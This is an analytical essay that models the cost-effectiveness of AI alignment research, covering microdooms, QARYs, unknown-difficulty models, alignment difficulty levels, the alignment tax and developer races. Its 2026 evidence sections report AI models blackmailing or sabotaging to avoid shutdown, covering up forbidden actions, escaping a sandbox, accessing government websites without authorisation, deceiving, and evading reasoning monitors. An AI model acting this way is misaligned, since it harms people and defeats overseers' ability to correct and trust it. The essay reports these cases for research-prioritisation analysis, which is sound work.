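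The calculation also treats the 1% and 5% as absolute reductions, since it never multiplies them by a starting risk. If the 5% is a relative reduction and the starting risk is 20%, the central figure falls from 10 microdooms per researcher to 2. Both figures are averages across researchers. If returns are logarithmic from the first researcher on, the marginal effect in a field of 2,500 is about an eighth of the average, which is 1.3 microdooms instead of 10, or 0.26 instead of 2.

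A commenter asked whether most safety researchers work on product safety, and whether the assumed risk reduction already accounted for research that has no bearing on extinction. The author answered that all the numbers had "gigantic error bars", and that anyone who thinks only 200 of the 2,000 researchers do worthwhile work can adjust the estimate. But dividing the same total reduction among 200 people makes each of them ten times as effective, so a newcomer with a one-in-ten chance of becoming one of them has the same expected effect as before. The objection lowers the estimate for a newcomer only if it lowers the total. Someone who learns that nine-tenths of the work is useless should expect less from the field, but how much less is unknown because nobody has measured the total.

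People who agree on what the field achieves in the next decade can still disagree about how many microdooms that averts, because a microdoom measures total existential risk and the estimate depends on the risk assumed for later periods. Suppose that research cuts the risk over the next ten years from 10% to 9%. If there is no risk afterwards, it averts 10,000 microdooms. If each of the following 49 decades also carries a 10% risk, humanity has about a 0.5% chance of surviving all 50 decades, and the same research averts about 57 microdooms.

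### Research years per dollar

At the illustrative cost of $200,000 per researcher-year, a ten-year career costs $2 million, so 8.7 microdooms per career is about 4.3 microdooms per $1 million. A budget of $1 billion would pay for 500 such careers and expand a field of 2,000 researchers to 2,500. On the logarithmic curve, this lowers the risk by 39 basis points, slightly less than the 43 obtained by multiplying the marginal figure by 500. The calculation assumes that 500 suitable people are available at that price.

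The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, commissioned models of programmes that bring people into safety research. The models measure results in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), which avoids assuming a total risk reduction. One QARY is a year of work by a research scientist of a standard ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of keeping AI systems reliable when someone gives them deliberately misleading inputs. The models weight other work by type of researcher, ability and relevance. With invented weights, a PhD student who counts as half a scientist, has twice the standard ability and works on a topic three times as relevant produces 3 QARYs a year. A programme's benefit is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the number without it, which excludes research participants would have done anyway.

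| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars, a summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find hidden flaws in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
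| Workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* found that student groups and stipends also compared favourably with paying a talented scientist directly for a year or a PhD student for five years. The Center presented the numbers as a starting point for discussion and did not fully endorse them.

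Much of the ranking depends on the weights. The models include a hypothetical prize that has the same design as the Trojan Detection Challenge but offers $15,000 less in award money and has a more relevant topic, discouraging AI systems from seeking power. The hypothetical prize yields 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the Trojan Detection Challenge, so a judgement about relevance can change the estimate by a factor of nearly 20.

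The date of the research matters about as much. In the models, research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, on the grounds that early work can shape a subfield while it is still small. At that rate, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when a student recruited today might finish a PhD. Somebody who expects research to become 20% more valuable each year, because later researchers will have more advanced AI models to study, would value a year of research today at only 0.23 of a year done then. The two valuations differ by a factor of 26, which could reverse a comparison between programmes for students and programmes for people already doing research.

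The Center did not convert its estimates to basis points because that would need strong assumptions about how research improves outcomes. Doing the conversion with Hazem's figures illustrates the difficulty. With a 5% relative reduction for each doubling, a corrected starting risk of 25% and a total of 15,000 researcher-years, one more researcher-year averts about 1.2 microdooms. If a QARY is worth the same, the $5,200 social event averted 180 microdooms, about as much as 20 entire careers at 8.7 microdooms each. Either the event produced far fewer than 150 QARYs, or a QARY is worth much less than an average year of safety research.

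The Center can rank research programmes without settling this, as long as a QARY from each programme lowers the risk by the same amount. But a donor choosing between research and political work needs the conversion, because the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders has no value in QARYs.

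## Estimating whether the research will succeed

The 2023 models assume a figure for how much the field will reduce risk in total, such as 20 percentage points. Judging how difficult alignment is gives some support for such a figure. Difficulty here means the research effort needed to align advanced AI well enough to avoid catastrophe, and it largely determines *s*, the probability that the research succeeds.

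Suppose the field will have spent $20 billion on alignment research by the time dangerous systems arrive, and a donor adds $100 million. The donation changes the outcome only if solving alignment takes between $20 billion and $20.1 billion of research. If it takes $5 billion, the field succeeds without the donor, and if it takes $500 billion, the field fails even with the donor's help. Nobody can predict the amount needed that precisely, so the donation has some expected value for anyone who thinks a figure near $20 billion is possible. It has almost none for someone who is sure that alignment is easy or sure that it is hopeless.

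*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* applies similar reasoning to individual problems. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to allow deployment while they can see an unsolved problem, so somebody will probably solve it in time, and extra work on it adds little. Work on problems that leaders overlook or misunderstand is worth more. This argument depends on the assumption that leaders will delay deployment until the problems they can see are solved.

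### A problem of unknown difficulty

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt, whose method underlies the Global Priorities Project's tool, proposed a way to estimate the chance of success when nobody knows a problem's difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten. The examples included building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values. People need to solve each problem only once, and no set of similar past problems shows how long each should take.

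The model treats difficulty as a threshold, *D*. Spending achieves nothing until the total reaches *D*, when it solves the whole problem. Cotton-Barratt suggests that the method applies only if someone is so uncertain about *D* that they give no more than about 30% probability to any range from some amount to ten times that amount. On a logarithmic scale, such beliefs form a wide, smooth hump. A flat line is a crude approximation, but it makes the mathematics easy and is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

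A flat line on a logarithmic scale is a log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling of *D* the same probability. If *D* lies somewhere between *L* and *H*, then before anyone starts work, the chance that a total of *z* will be enough is

P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/L) ÷ ln(H/L)

Now suppose that researchers have spent *x* without success, so *D* must be greater than *x*. The prior probability of that was ln(H/x) ÷ ln(H/L). The prior probability that *D* lies between *x* and *x* + *d* was ln((x+d)/x) ÷ ln(H/L). Dividing the second expression by the first gives the chance that a further *d* solves the problem:

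**chance of success = ln((x+d)/x) ÷ ln(H/x)**

The lower limit *L* cancels out, so the only guess left is *H*, the most that the problem could plausibly take. With invented figures of $2 billion spent so far and $100 million to add, the chance is about 0.8% if *H* is $1 trillion and 3% if *H* is $10 billion. Here is the chance that the next $100 million solves the problem for a few other cases:

| Spent so far | H = $10 billion | H = $100 billion | H = $1 trillion |
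|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 10% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| $2 billion | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| $9 billion | 10% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

If $2 billion has already been spent, raising *H* a hundredfold lowers the chance by a factor of only about four. Past spending usually matters more than *H*. If *H* is $1 trillion, raising past spending tenfold, from $200 million to $2 billion, lowers the chance by a factor of six. When *d* is small compared with *x*, the formula is close to (d/x) ÷ ln(H/x), which gives the logarithmic returns assumed in the microdooms curve.

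The bottom left figure, 10%, comes from the sharp upper limit. Once spending passes about 37% of *H*, each further failure raises the estimated chance that the next dollar will solve the problem, because the limit implies that the problem will be solved before spending reaches *H*. In practice, anyone who had spent $9 billion without success would probably decide that the $10 billion limit was too low.

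A Pareto distribution avoids this because it has no upper limit. Cotton-Barratt derives it from complete ignorance about the scale of the problem. Under this distribution, the chance of success per extra dollar is α/x, where α is larger for problems that are likely to be easier. α has to be about 0.16 to match the 0.8% above and about 0.62 to match the 3%. *H* is preferable for a practical reason: most people can at least argue about the largest plausible cost, but few have any intuition about α.

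A follow-up paper, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), turned the model into a formula for the expected benefit per dollar. It gives a mathematical meaning to tractability, which funders often score by intuition. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* defines tractability as the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. In the model, tractability is 1 ÷ ln(*H*/*x*), so if *x*, the amount already spent, is $2 billion and *H* is $1 trillion, spending 1% more adds about 0.16 percentage points to the chance of success.

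A single best guess at *H* can be misleading. For someone who thinks *H* is equally likely to be $10 billion or $1 trillion, the average chance of success is 1.9%. Using $100 billion, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives only 1.2%.

The chance that the next $100 million solves the problem is also higher than the chance that it makes the difference. If the difficulty is $2.05 billion and other funders are going to take the total to $20 billion, they will soon solve the problem themselves. The donor then matters only if the difficulty is between $20 billion and $20.1 billion. With $2 billion already spent and an *H* of $1 trillion, the probability of that is ln(20.1/20) ÷ ln(500), or 0.08%, a tenth of the earlier figure. An estimate that uses 0.8% for *s* therefore needs a *c* of about 0.9 to allow for the other funders. (Neither figure counts the benefit of getting the result sooner.)

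This distinction also answers an objection to the formula. Researchers can often see that a solution is not close, so the chance that another $100 today will produce fusion power is practically zero, whatever the formula gives. But a donation now increases the total the field will have spent by the deadline, and Cotton-Barratt argues that the poor prospects of the next few dollars have much less effect on the chance of success by then.

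### What a single threshold leaves out

The formula assumes that enough money will eventually solve the problem. Someone who now gives a 20% chance that alignment has no solution should multiply the formula's result by 0.8, which would lower 0.8% to about 0.6%. The formula also assumes that people would recognise success. They would recognise a mathematical proof, but a method that seems to align today's models may fail on more capable ones, so deciding that $2 billion has been spent without success takes judgement.

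Knowing part of the cost changes the shape of the distribution of difficulty. If any method would need, say, $5 billion of testing, the difficulty cannot be below $5 billion and may well be just above it. If a slow route is known to be certain to work, the difficulty cannot exceed the cost of that route, and a large share of the probability falls at that cost.

The formula gives very different chances of success for different alignment agendas. Suppose one agenda has received $50 million and its difficulty is also log-uniform up to $1 trillion. Another $100 million would triple its funding and have an 11% chance of success, against 0.8% for an agenda that has already had $2 billion. This favors neglected agendas, but their advantage is easy to exaggerate. An agenda may have little money because the people who looked at it thought it was hopeless. And if alignment is very hard, the agendas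 may all fail for the same reason, so adding up their separate chances would overstate the chance that at least one succeeds.

A threshold model also leaves out partial success. A method that catches half of all dangerous systems counts as a failure, even though it could be very valuable. The opposite mistake is to treat a problem as half solved when researchers have answered half of its questions. Cotton-Barratt notes that one sub-question may contain nearly all the difficulty, in which case progress on the others helps very little.

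Money also cannot buy some of the required effort. Attendees of the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security broadly agreed that the field lacks talent more than funding. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also argues that some of the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, and that researchers can make little progress on them without such systems. A dollar spent before those systems exist buys less of the relevant research than a dollar spent afterwards, but the formula treats the two as equal.

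### Scales of difficulty

Most people who discuss the difficulty of aligning advanced AI describe what it would take, but don't estimate the cost in dollars. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides the possibilities into three scenarios. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

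The value of each kind of work depends on how difficult alignment is. If alignment is easy, misuse and shifts in power between countries are larger problems than misalignment, and safety research mostly brings the benefits of AI sooner. Anthropic expects research to have its greatest effect in the intermediate case, where better methods could decide the outcome. If alignment is practically impossible, new training methods achieve little, but evidence that they fail could persuade governments to stop development. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's approach is great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they are well beyond that.

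Sammy Martin refined the idea in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). He built on a difficulty scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic that ran from making a steam engine work to solving problems like P versus NP in computer science. Each of Martin's levels is defined by the least advanced technique that would be enough to align transformative AI.

| Level | What would be enough | Why easier techniques would fail |
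|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training with sensible goals | – |
| 2 | Training on human ratings of the AI's behaviour | Crude instructions miss unusual cases |
| 3 | Adding ratings by AI systems that follow written principles | Human ratings are too few and too unclear |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise work they could not check alone | Systems learn to deceive human judges |
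| 5 | The same, improved by AI research assistants | People cannot design good enough oversight themselves |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects a model's internal workings | Deceptive systems behave perfectly under observation |
| 7 | Experiments on contained but dangerous systems | Systems hide from the inspection tools |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise | Abilities jump too suddenly for safe experiments |
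| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | No deep learning system can be aligned |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

The levels are ranks, so level 8 is not twice as hard as level 4. Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. Martin placed the methods developers were using in 2023 between levels 2 and 3.

If alignment is easy, more effort should go to addressing misuse, economic disruption and international politics. The risk of people misusing an aligned system does not depend on how hard it was to align, so it makes up a larger share of the total risk. If alignment is moderately hard, scalable oversight, AI-assisted research and interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations) become more valuable, as do policies that give the leading developers time to use these methods. If alignment is very hard, testing and interpretability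 are still useful, but mainly for showing that the danger is real and building support for a halt.

A donor can turn a probability for each level into a value for *s*. Suppose the donor gives level 6 a 20% chance of being the true level and expects the field to master everything up to level 5 without help. A programme with an even chance of delivering the level 6 technique then raises the probability of success by 10 percentage points. It adds nothing if the true level is lower, because easier methods would be enough, or if the true level is higher. Martin adds that research below the true level may do harm by making systems look safer than they are. Not knowing the true level, Olah chose to support any method beyond the current frontier that would reduce the risk in some scenarios and that nobody else would work on.

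People who agree about every technique in the table can still disagree about how difficult alignment is, because they have different goals. Some want a method that works however capable AI becomes. Others, including Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, think it is enough to align a system that can take over alignment research, which might require only one of the lower levels.

### Evidence from 2026

Several results from 2026 are evidence about which level is correct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure called agentic misalignment. Its tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these actions in 22% of runs.

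The team tried the obvious remedy of training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and it fell to about 1% with almost three times as much data. The team then got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations were nothing like the tests and totaled 3 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 85 million.

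How well such training carries over to new situations matters more for difficulty than any single score, because nobody can rehearse every situation an advanced system will meet. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Training on the advice conversations did better on such an audit. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the gains from the constitutional documents survived later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on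 beforehand.

These findings make the lower levels more plausible for today's models, but they are much weaker evidence about systems more capable than people. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, could not rule out failures their tests missed, and noted that current models are not yet capable enough for such failures to be catastrophic. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

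An example with invented figures shows how much to conclude from a result like this. Suppose someone gives 30% to alignment being easy, 50% to it being moderately difficult and 20% to it being practically impossible. They think the result was 90% likely if alignment is easy and 60% likely otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability that alignment is easy rises to 39%, and the probability that it is moderately difficult falls to 43%. The result lowers their estimate of the risk, but it also slightly lowers the value they should place on extra research, since the field is less likely to need it.

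By December the same company was reporting less encouraging results. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Supervision by reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other systems had meanwhile used cyber exploits against real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The methods from *Teaching Claude Why* evidently leave much unsolved, because Anthropic has applied them to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

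The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct kind of training generalised badly, and they judged the better methods by a limited set of tests on older models. Lindsey describes what happens across many models and situations. Together, the accounts suggest that good generalisation is possible but that developers cannot yet count on it. The decline in readable reasoning is clearer evidence of greater difficulty, because at level 4 and above we would expect a safeguard like this to weaken as models improve.

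Lindsey also reported that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, towards research that could help within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Lindsey mostly attributes the team's change to urgent present needs, such as investigating incidents, so it is only weak evidence that level 6 is out of reach. Still, an estimate for interpretability based on the earlier, more ambitious agenda needs revising.

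AI systems are also starting to do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. But the team chose these failures because public benchmarks already measure them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

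Automation could greatly raise the field's chance of success without much raising the chance that one donor's money makes the difference. In the earlier example, with $2 billion already spent and an *H* of $1 trillion, a field whose total spending reaches $20 billion has a 37% chance of solving the problem. If automation made every future dollar buy ten times as much research, that chance would be 73%. The donor's $100 million would buy as much research as $1 billion would without automation, but everyone else's future spending would also buy ten times as much, so the chance that the donation makes the difference would rise only from 0.08% to 0.09%.

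Even people who are pleased with current models disagree about what comes next. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike calls the work so far alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman yet, and Hubinger agrees that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem. Dalrymple, another researcher, finds current models more aligned than expected, but the low end of Dalrymple's range for existential risk is 5%.

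Attendees' memos for the February 2026 summit show a wider split. Some thought that alignment could be solvable and that developers had already dealt with much of the worrying behaviour in models trained by reinforcement learning. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous in more capable systems. They also disagreed about whether handing alignment research to AI counts as a strategy or just means hoping that it will work.

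This disagreement may affect the value of research less than one would expect. In an invented example, an optimist gives a 60% chance that alignment is easy, 30% that it is moderately difficult and 10% that it is impossible, while a pessimist gives 10%, 30% and 60%. Both assume that misalignment will cause a catastrophe unless alignment is easy or research succeeds. The optimist's addressable risk is 40%, and research could prevent three-quarters of it. The pessimist's is 90%, and research could prevent a third. Both should conclude that research can lower the risk by at most 30 percentage points. But combining the pessimist's risk with the optimist's chance of success would give a maximum of 68 points, and the reverse would give 13.

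## Estimating whether developers will use the result

A method for aligning AI lowers the risk only if the developers of the most capable systems use it, but it may make their systems weaker, slower to release or more expensive to run. Researchers call these disadvantages, compared with an unaligned system, the alignment tax. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, popularised the term in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* quotes him on a possible tension between an AI being competent and robustly trying to do what its user wants. According to LessWrong's *alignment tax*, nobody has any reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero, while at the maximum tax a system loses all its performance when it is aligned.

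The adoption probability *d* depends on where a method falls between these extremes and on how much tax developers are willing to pay.

### What the tax consists of

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described three burdens of aligning a model. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. A development tax is the resources spent on alignment work, including researchers' time, computing power and money paid to people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having a version aligned well enough to release.

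A developer can convert lost performance into a running cost by working out how much extra computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model has to generate two answers to every question and keep the better one, it uses twice as much computing, which is a tax of 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs four answers on one task in ten. By the same definition the tax should be 30%, because the unaligned model would have generated one of the four anyway.

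A method that needs extra computing power is harder to adopt when computing power is scarce. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 to preserve capacity for existing subscribers. If a developer with such a shortage adopted a method that needs 25% more computing power per request, it could answer only 80% as many requests with the same chips.

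Leike's figures for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings to follow instructions, show that the performance tax can be positive or negative depending on what one measures. The first version did worse than the unaligned model on some tests of question answering and translation, though OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. But people clearly preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of an unaligned GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. For most customers the tax was negative, meaning that alignment made the model more useful, at least before counting legitimate requests that it refused.

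Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT's development tax was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of the alignment work does not depend on the model's size, so the same work would be 0.5–2% of the cost of a model ten times as expensive. The time tax also fell, from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three for later models, because OpenAI could reuse code and data. Leike warned against extrapolating from this, since the same techniques will stop working on sufficiently capable models.

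A delay does more commercial harm when rivals release models quickly. If a model would sell well for a year before a competitor overtook it, delaying its release by three months for alignment work uses up a quarter of that time. If a competitor would overtake it after only four months, the same delay uses up three-quarters.

AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date, and shows why a single percentage can mislead. It rates value learning, which means training advanced AI to have human values, as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost but poor on date, because it is probably harder to get right than other proposals. Such a method suits a world that changes slowly, but developers in a close race might skip it even if it works well.

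### Making a method cheaper and making it possible

The EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarises Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax: paying it and reducing it. People can persuade individual developers to pay it, or help groups of developers coordinate to do so. They can reduce it by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align, or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

Research can raise *s*, the probability of success, by producing the first working method, or raise *d* by reducing the tax on a working method. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a method will exist (*s*) and a 40% chance that developers will use it if it does (*d*), so the chance that they end up using it is 12%. A project that raises *s* to 40% adds 4 percentage points, and one that reduces the tax enough to raise *d* to 80% adds 12. Together they add 20 points, more than the 16 from summing their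 separate effects, because the gain from raising either probability is proportional to the other.

Developers' willingness to make sacrifices for safety can matter more than either kind of research. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* sets out a technical strategy for a scenario called Plan C, in which a responsible company is in the lead and its managers will make very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. The value of research meant for Plan C depends on how likely that scenario is.

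Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of an AI takeover is 20% if the leading developer is willing to use alignment research and 60% otherwise, and that there is a 25% chance the leader will be willing. The overall risk is then 50%. A technical advance that halves the risk under a willing leader, but that no other leader would use, lowers the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points. Raising the chance of a willing leader from 25% to 50% lowers it by 10 points. The second change may be much harder to bring about, so these figures alone are not enough to decide where a donor's money should go.

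### How adoption depends on the tax

Each developer has a highest tax it would accept, which outsiders can only guess. The adoption probability for a method with a tax of *τ* is the probability that this limit is at least *τ*, so it falls or stays the same as the tax rises. Anything that makes developers willing to accept a higher tax raises the adoption probability at every level of tax.

A company that only wants to make money will adopt a method if

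**cost of the method < extra sales + accident losses avoided + penalties avoided**

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, so a 5% tax costs it $1 billion a year. Suppose also that the method lowers the yearly probability of an accident causing $10 billion in damage by two percentage points. If courts would make the developer pay for all the damage, the method saves it an average of $200 million a year. If customers are indifferent, the developer will adopt the method only if it also avoids more than $800 million a year in expected penalties. At a 1% tax, the savings on damages alone would equal the cost.

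Liability is a weak incentive to prevent existential catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth and nobody can sue it after human extinction. Liability gives developers the strongest incentive to adopt methods that also prevent smaller accidents.

Customers can make developers more or less likely to adopt alignment techniques. They rewarded OpenAI for InstructGPT, but Leike mentions that its image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses, saw less use than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer safeguards. The products differed in other ways too, so the safeguards may not have been the reason. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who buy access to language models can easily switch supplier. Competition isn't the only obstacle, because a monopolist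 also loses sales if its product is worse and loses revenue for each day of delay.

Regulation that applies to every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of taking more care, but not the cost. Without such regulation, companies must weigh a visible expense against an accident that may never happen. The post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* observes that YouTube, Microsoft and Amazon probably wish they had taken more care with some of their systems, if only to avoid the bad publicity, but that the risk of losing to a faster rival is more salient beforehand.

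Suppose that research cuts the tax on a method from 20% to 5%, and that this raises adoption from 40% to 80%. If full adoption would remove one percentage point of existential risk, the research would remove 40 basis points. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted to these two adoption rates gives 69% adoption at a tax of 10% and 88% at zero tax. Some developers may decline even a method with no tax because they do not trust it or prefer their own.

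A high alignment tax matters less for AI systems that do alignment research, because those systems do not have to win customers. In Leike's example, the alignment work for a new model would add 1% to its development cost if unaligned systems could do it, and only 11% if aligned systems with a 1,000% tax did it. Leike concluded that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for such work if it finished in time.

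### When several developers have to adopt

The 40 basis point estimate is based on the assumption that halving adoption halves the reduction in risk. That is reasonable if each developer is equally likely to cause the catastrophe. But a single unaligned system might be enough to cause it, in which case every developer has to adopt the method. Or the first developer to adopt it might be able to use its aligned systems to protect everyone from the others.

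The table compares these cases for five developers, each with a 40% chance of adopting at a tax of 20%, an 80% chance at 5%, and an 88% chance at zero. The first two columns after the description give the expected share of the one-point reduction that developers achieve. The last two give the value of cutting the tax, in basis points.

| What removes the risk | Share achieved at 20% tax | Share achieved at 5% tax | Value of cutting the tax from 20% to 5% | Value of cutting it from 5% to zero |
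|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by any one developer | 92% | 99.97% | 8 | 0.03 |
| Each adoption removes a fifth of the risk | 40% | 80% | 40 | 8 |
| Adoption by all five, deciding independently | 1% | 33% | 32 | 20 |

If all five developers must adopt the method, it is worth only about 1 basis point at a tax of 20%, and nearly all its value comes from the later work that reduces the tax. Eliminating the last 5% of tax is then worth two and a half times as much as when each adoption counts separately.

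Developers probably don't decide independently, because they face the same laws, customers and news. If all five always made the same choice, there would be a 40% chance that they all adopt the method at the higher tax and an 80% chance at the lower one. The value of cutting the tax would rise only from 32 to 40 basis points, but the original method, with the higher tax, would be worth 40 basis points instead of 1. The estimated value of a high-tax method therefore depends heavily on how correlated developers' decisions are.

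The chance that every developer adopts a result also depends heavily on the least willing one. Suppose four companies each have a 95% chance of adopting it and a fifth has a 20% chance. The chance that all five adopt it is 16%. Making the first four certain to adopt it would raise that to 20%, while raising the fifth company's chance to 40% would raise it to 33%.

### Races

These examples treat each developer's adoption probability as given. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model in which that probability results from competition. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random from a range and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every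 team, but teams differ in their enmity, which is how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to do so itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains a better chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it does win. With equally spread skill levels, these effects balance when

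**safety = range of skill ÷ (number of teams × enmity)**

with a maximum of 1. If skill ranges from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, two teams choose full safety. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Reducing enmity to 0.4 would restore full safety even with five teams. A wider range of skill also helps, because luck and ability then decide more of the race and cutting corners decides less.

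Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. When two teams' skills are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, again up to 1. If the leader chose a higher level, the other team would cut its own safety far enough to overtake. With the same range of skill and an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 42%, compared with zero when skills are unknown.

The original model fixes the amount of skill that a team gives up for each unit of safety. If research halved that amount, the safety level given by the formula would double. With five teams, it would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. With two teams who do not know each other's skill, nothing would change, because they already choose full safety. In this model, research that reduces the skill lost to safety helps most where competition is strong.

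The model has a single winner, and its teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Real developers may underestimate the danger and cut safety further, or may be able to share a market with rivals and have less reason to race. In later safety-performance models, developers also choose how capable to make their systems, and more capable systems are harder to keep safe. When safety becomes easier to achieve in these models, developers may build more capable systems instead of lowering the risk. For example, suppose risk is proportional to capability, and a method halves the risk at any given level of capability. If developers respond by deploying systems that are 50% more capable, the risk falls by only a quarter.

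### Evidence for setting the adoption probability

Developers readily adopt methods that require few resources or improve the product. According to Leike, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all trained their assistants through much the same sequence of human demonstrations and ratings. More recently, Anthropic adopted the methods from *Teaching Claude Why*. Its advice conversations needed very little data, so this part of the development tax was small. An adoption probability close to 1 seems reasonable for a method like this, at least for the company that invents it.

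OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are evidence about whether developers will adopt more demanding measures. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, gave another reason for caution, early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's threshold for critical cyber capabilities.

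In late September OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. A few days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more prone than its predecessors to deception and to going beyond what it was supposed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

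This was a time-to-deployment tax, and OpenAI accepted it in a competitive market. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models and that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Investors were also reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Anyone who thought a leading developer would never hold back a finished model for safety reasons should raise their estimate of *d*.

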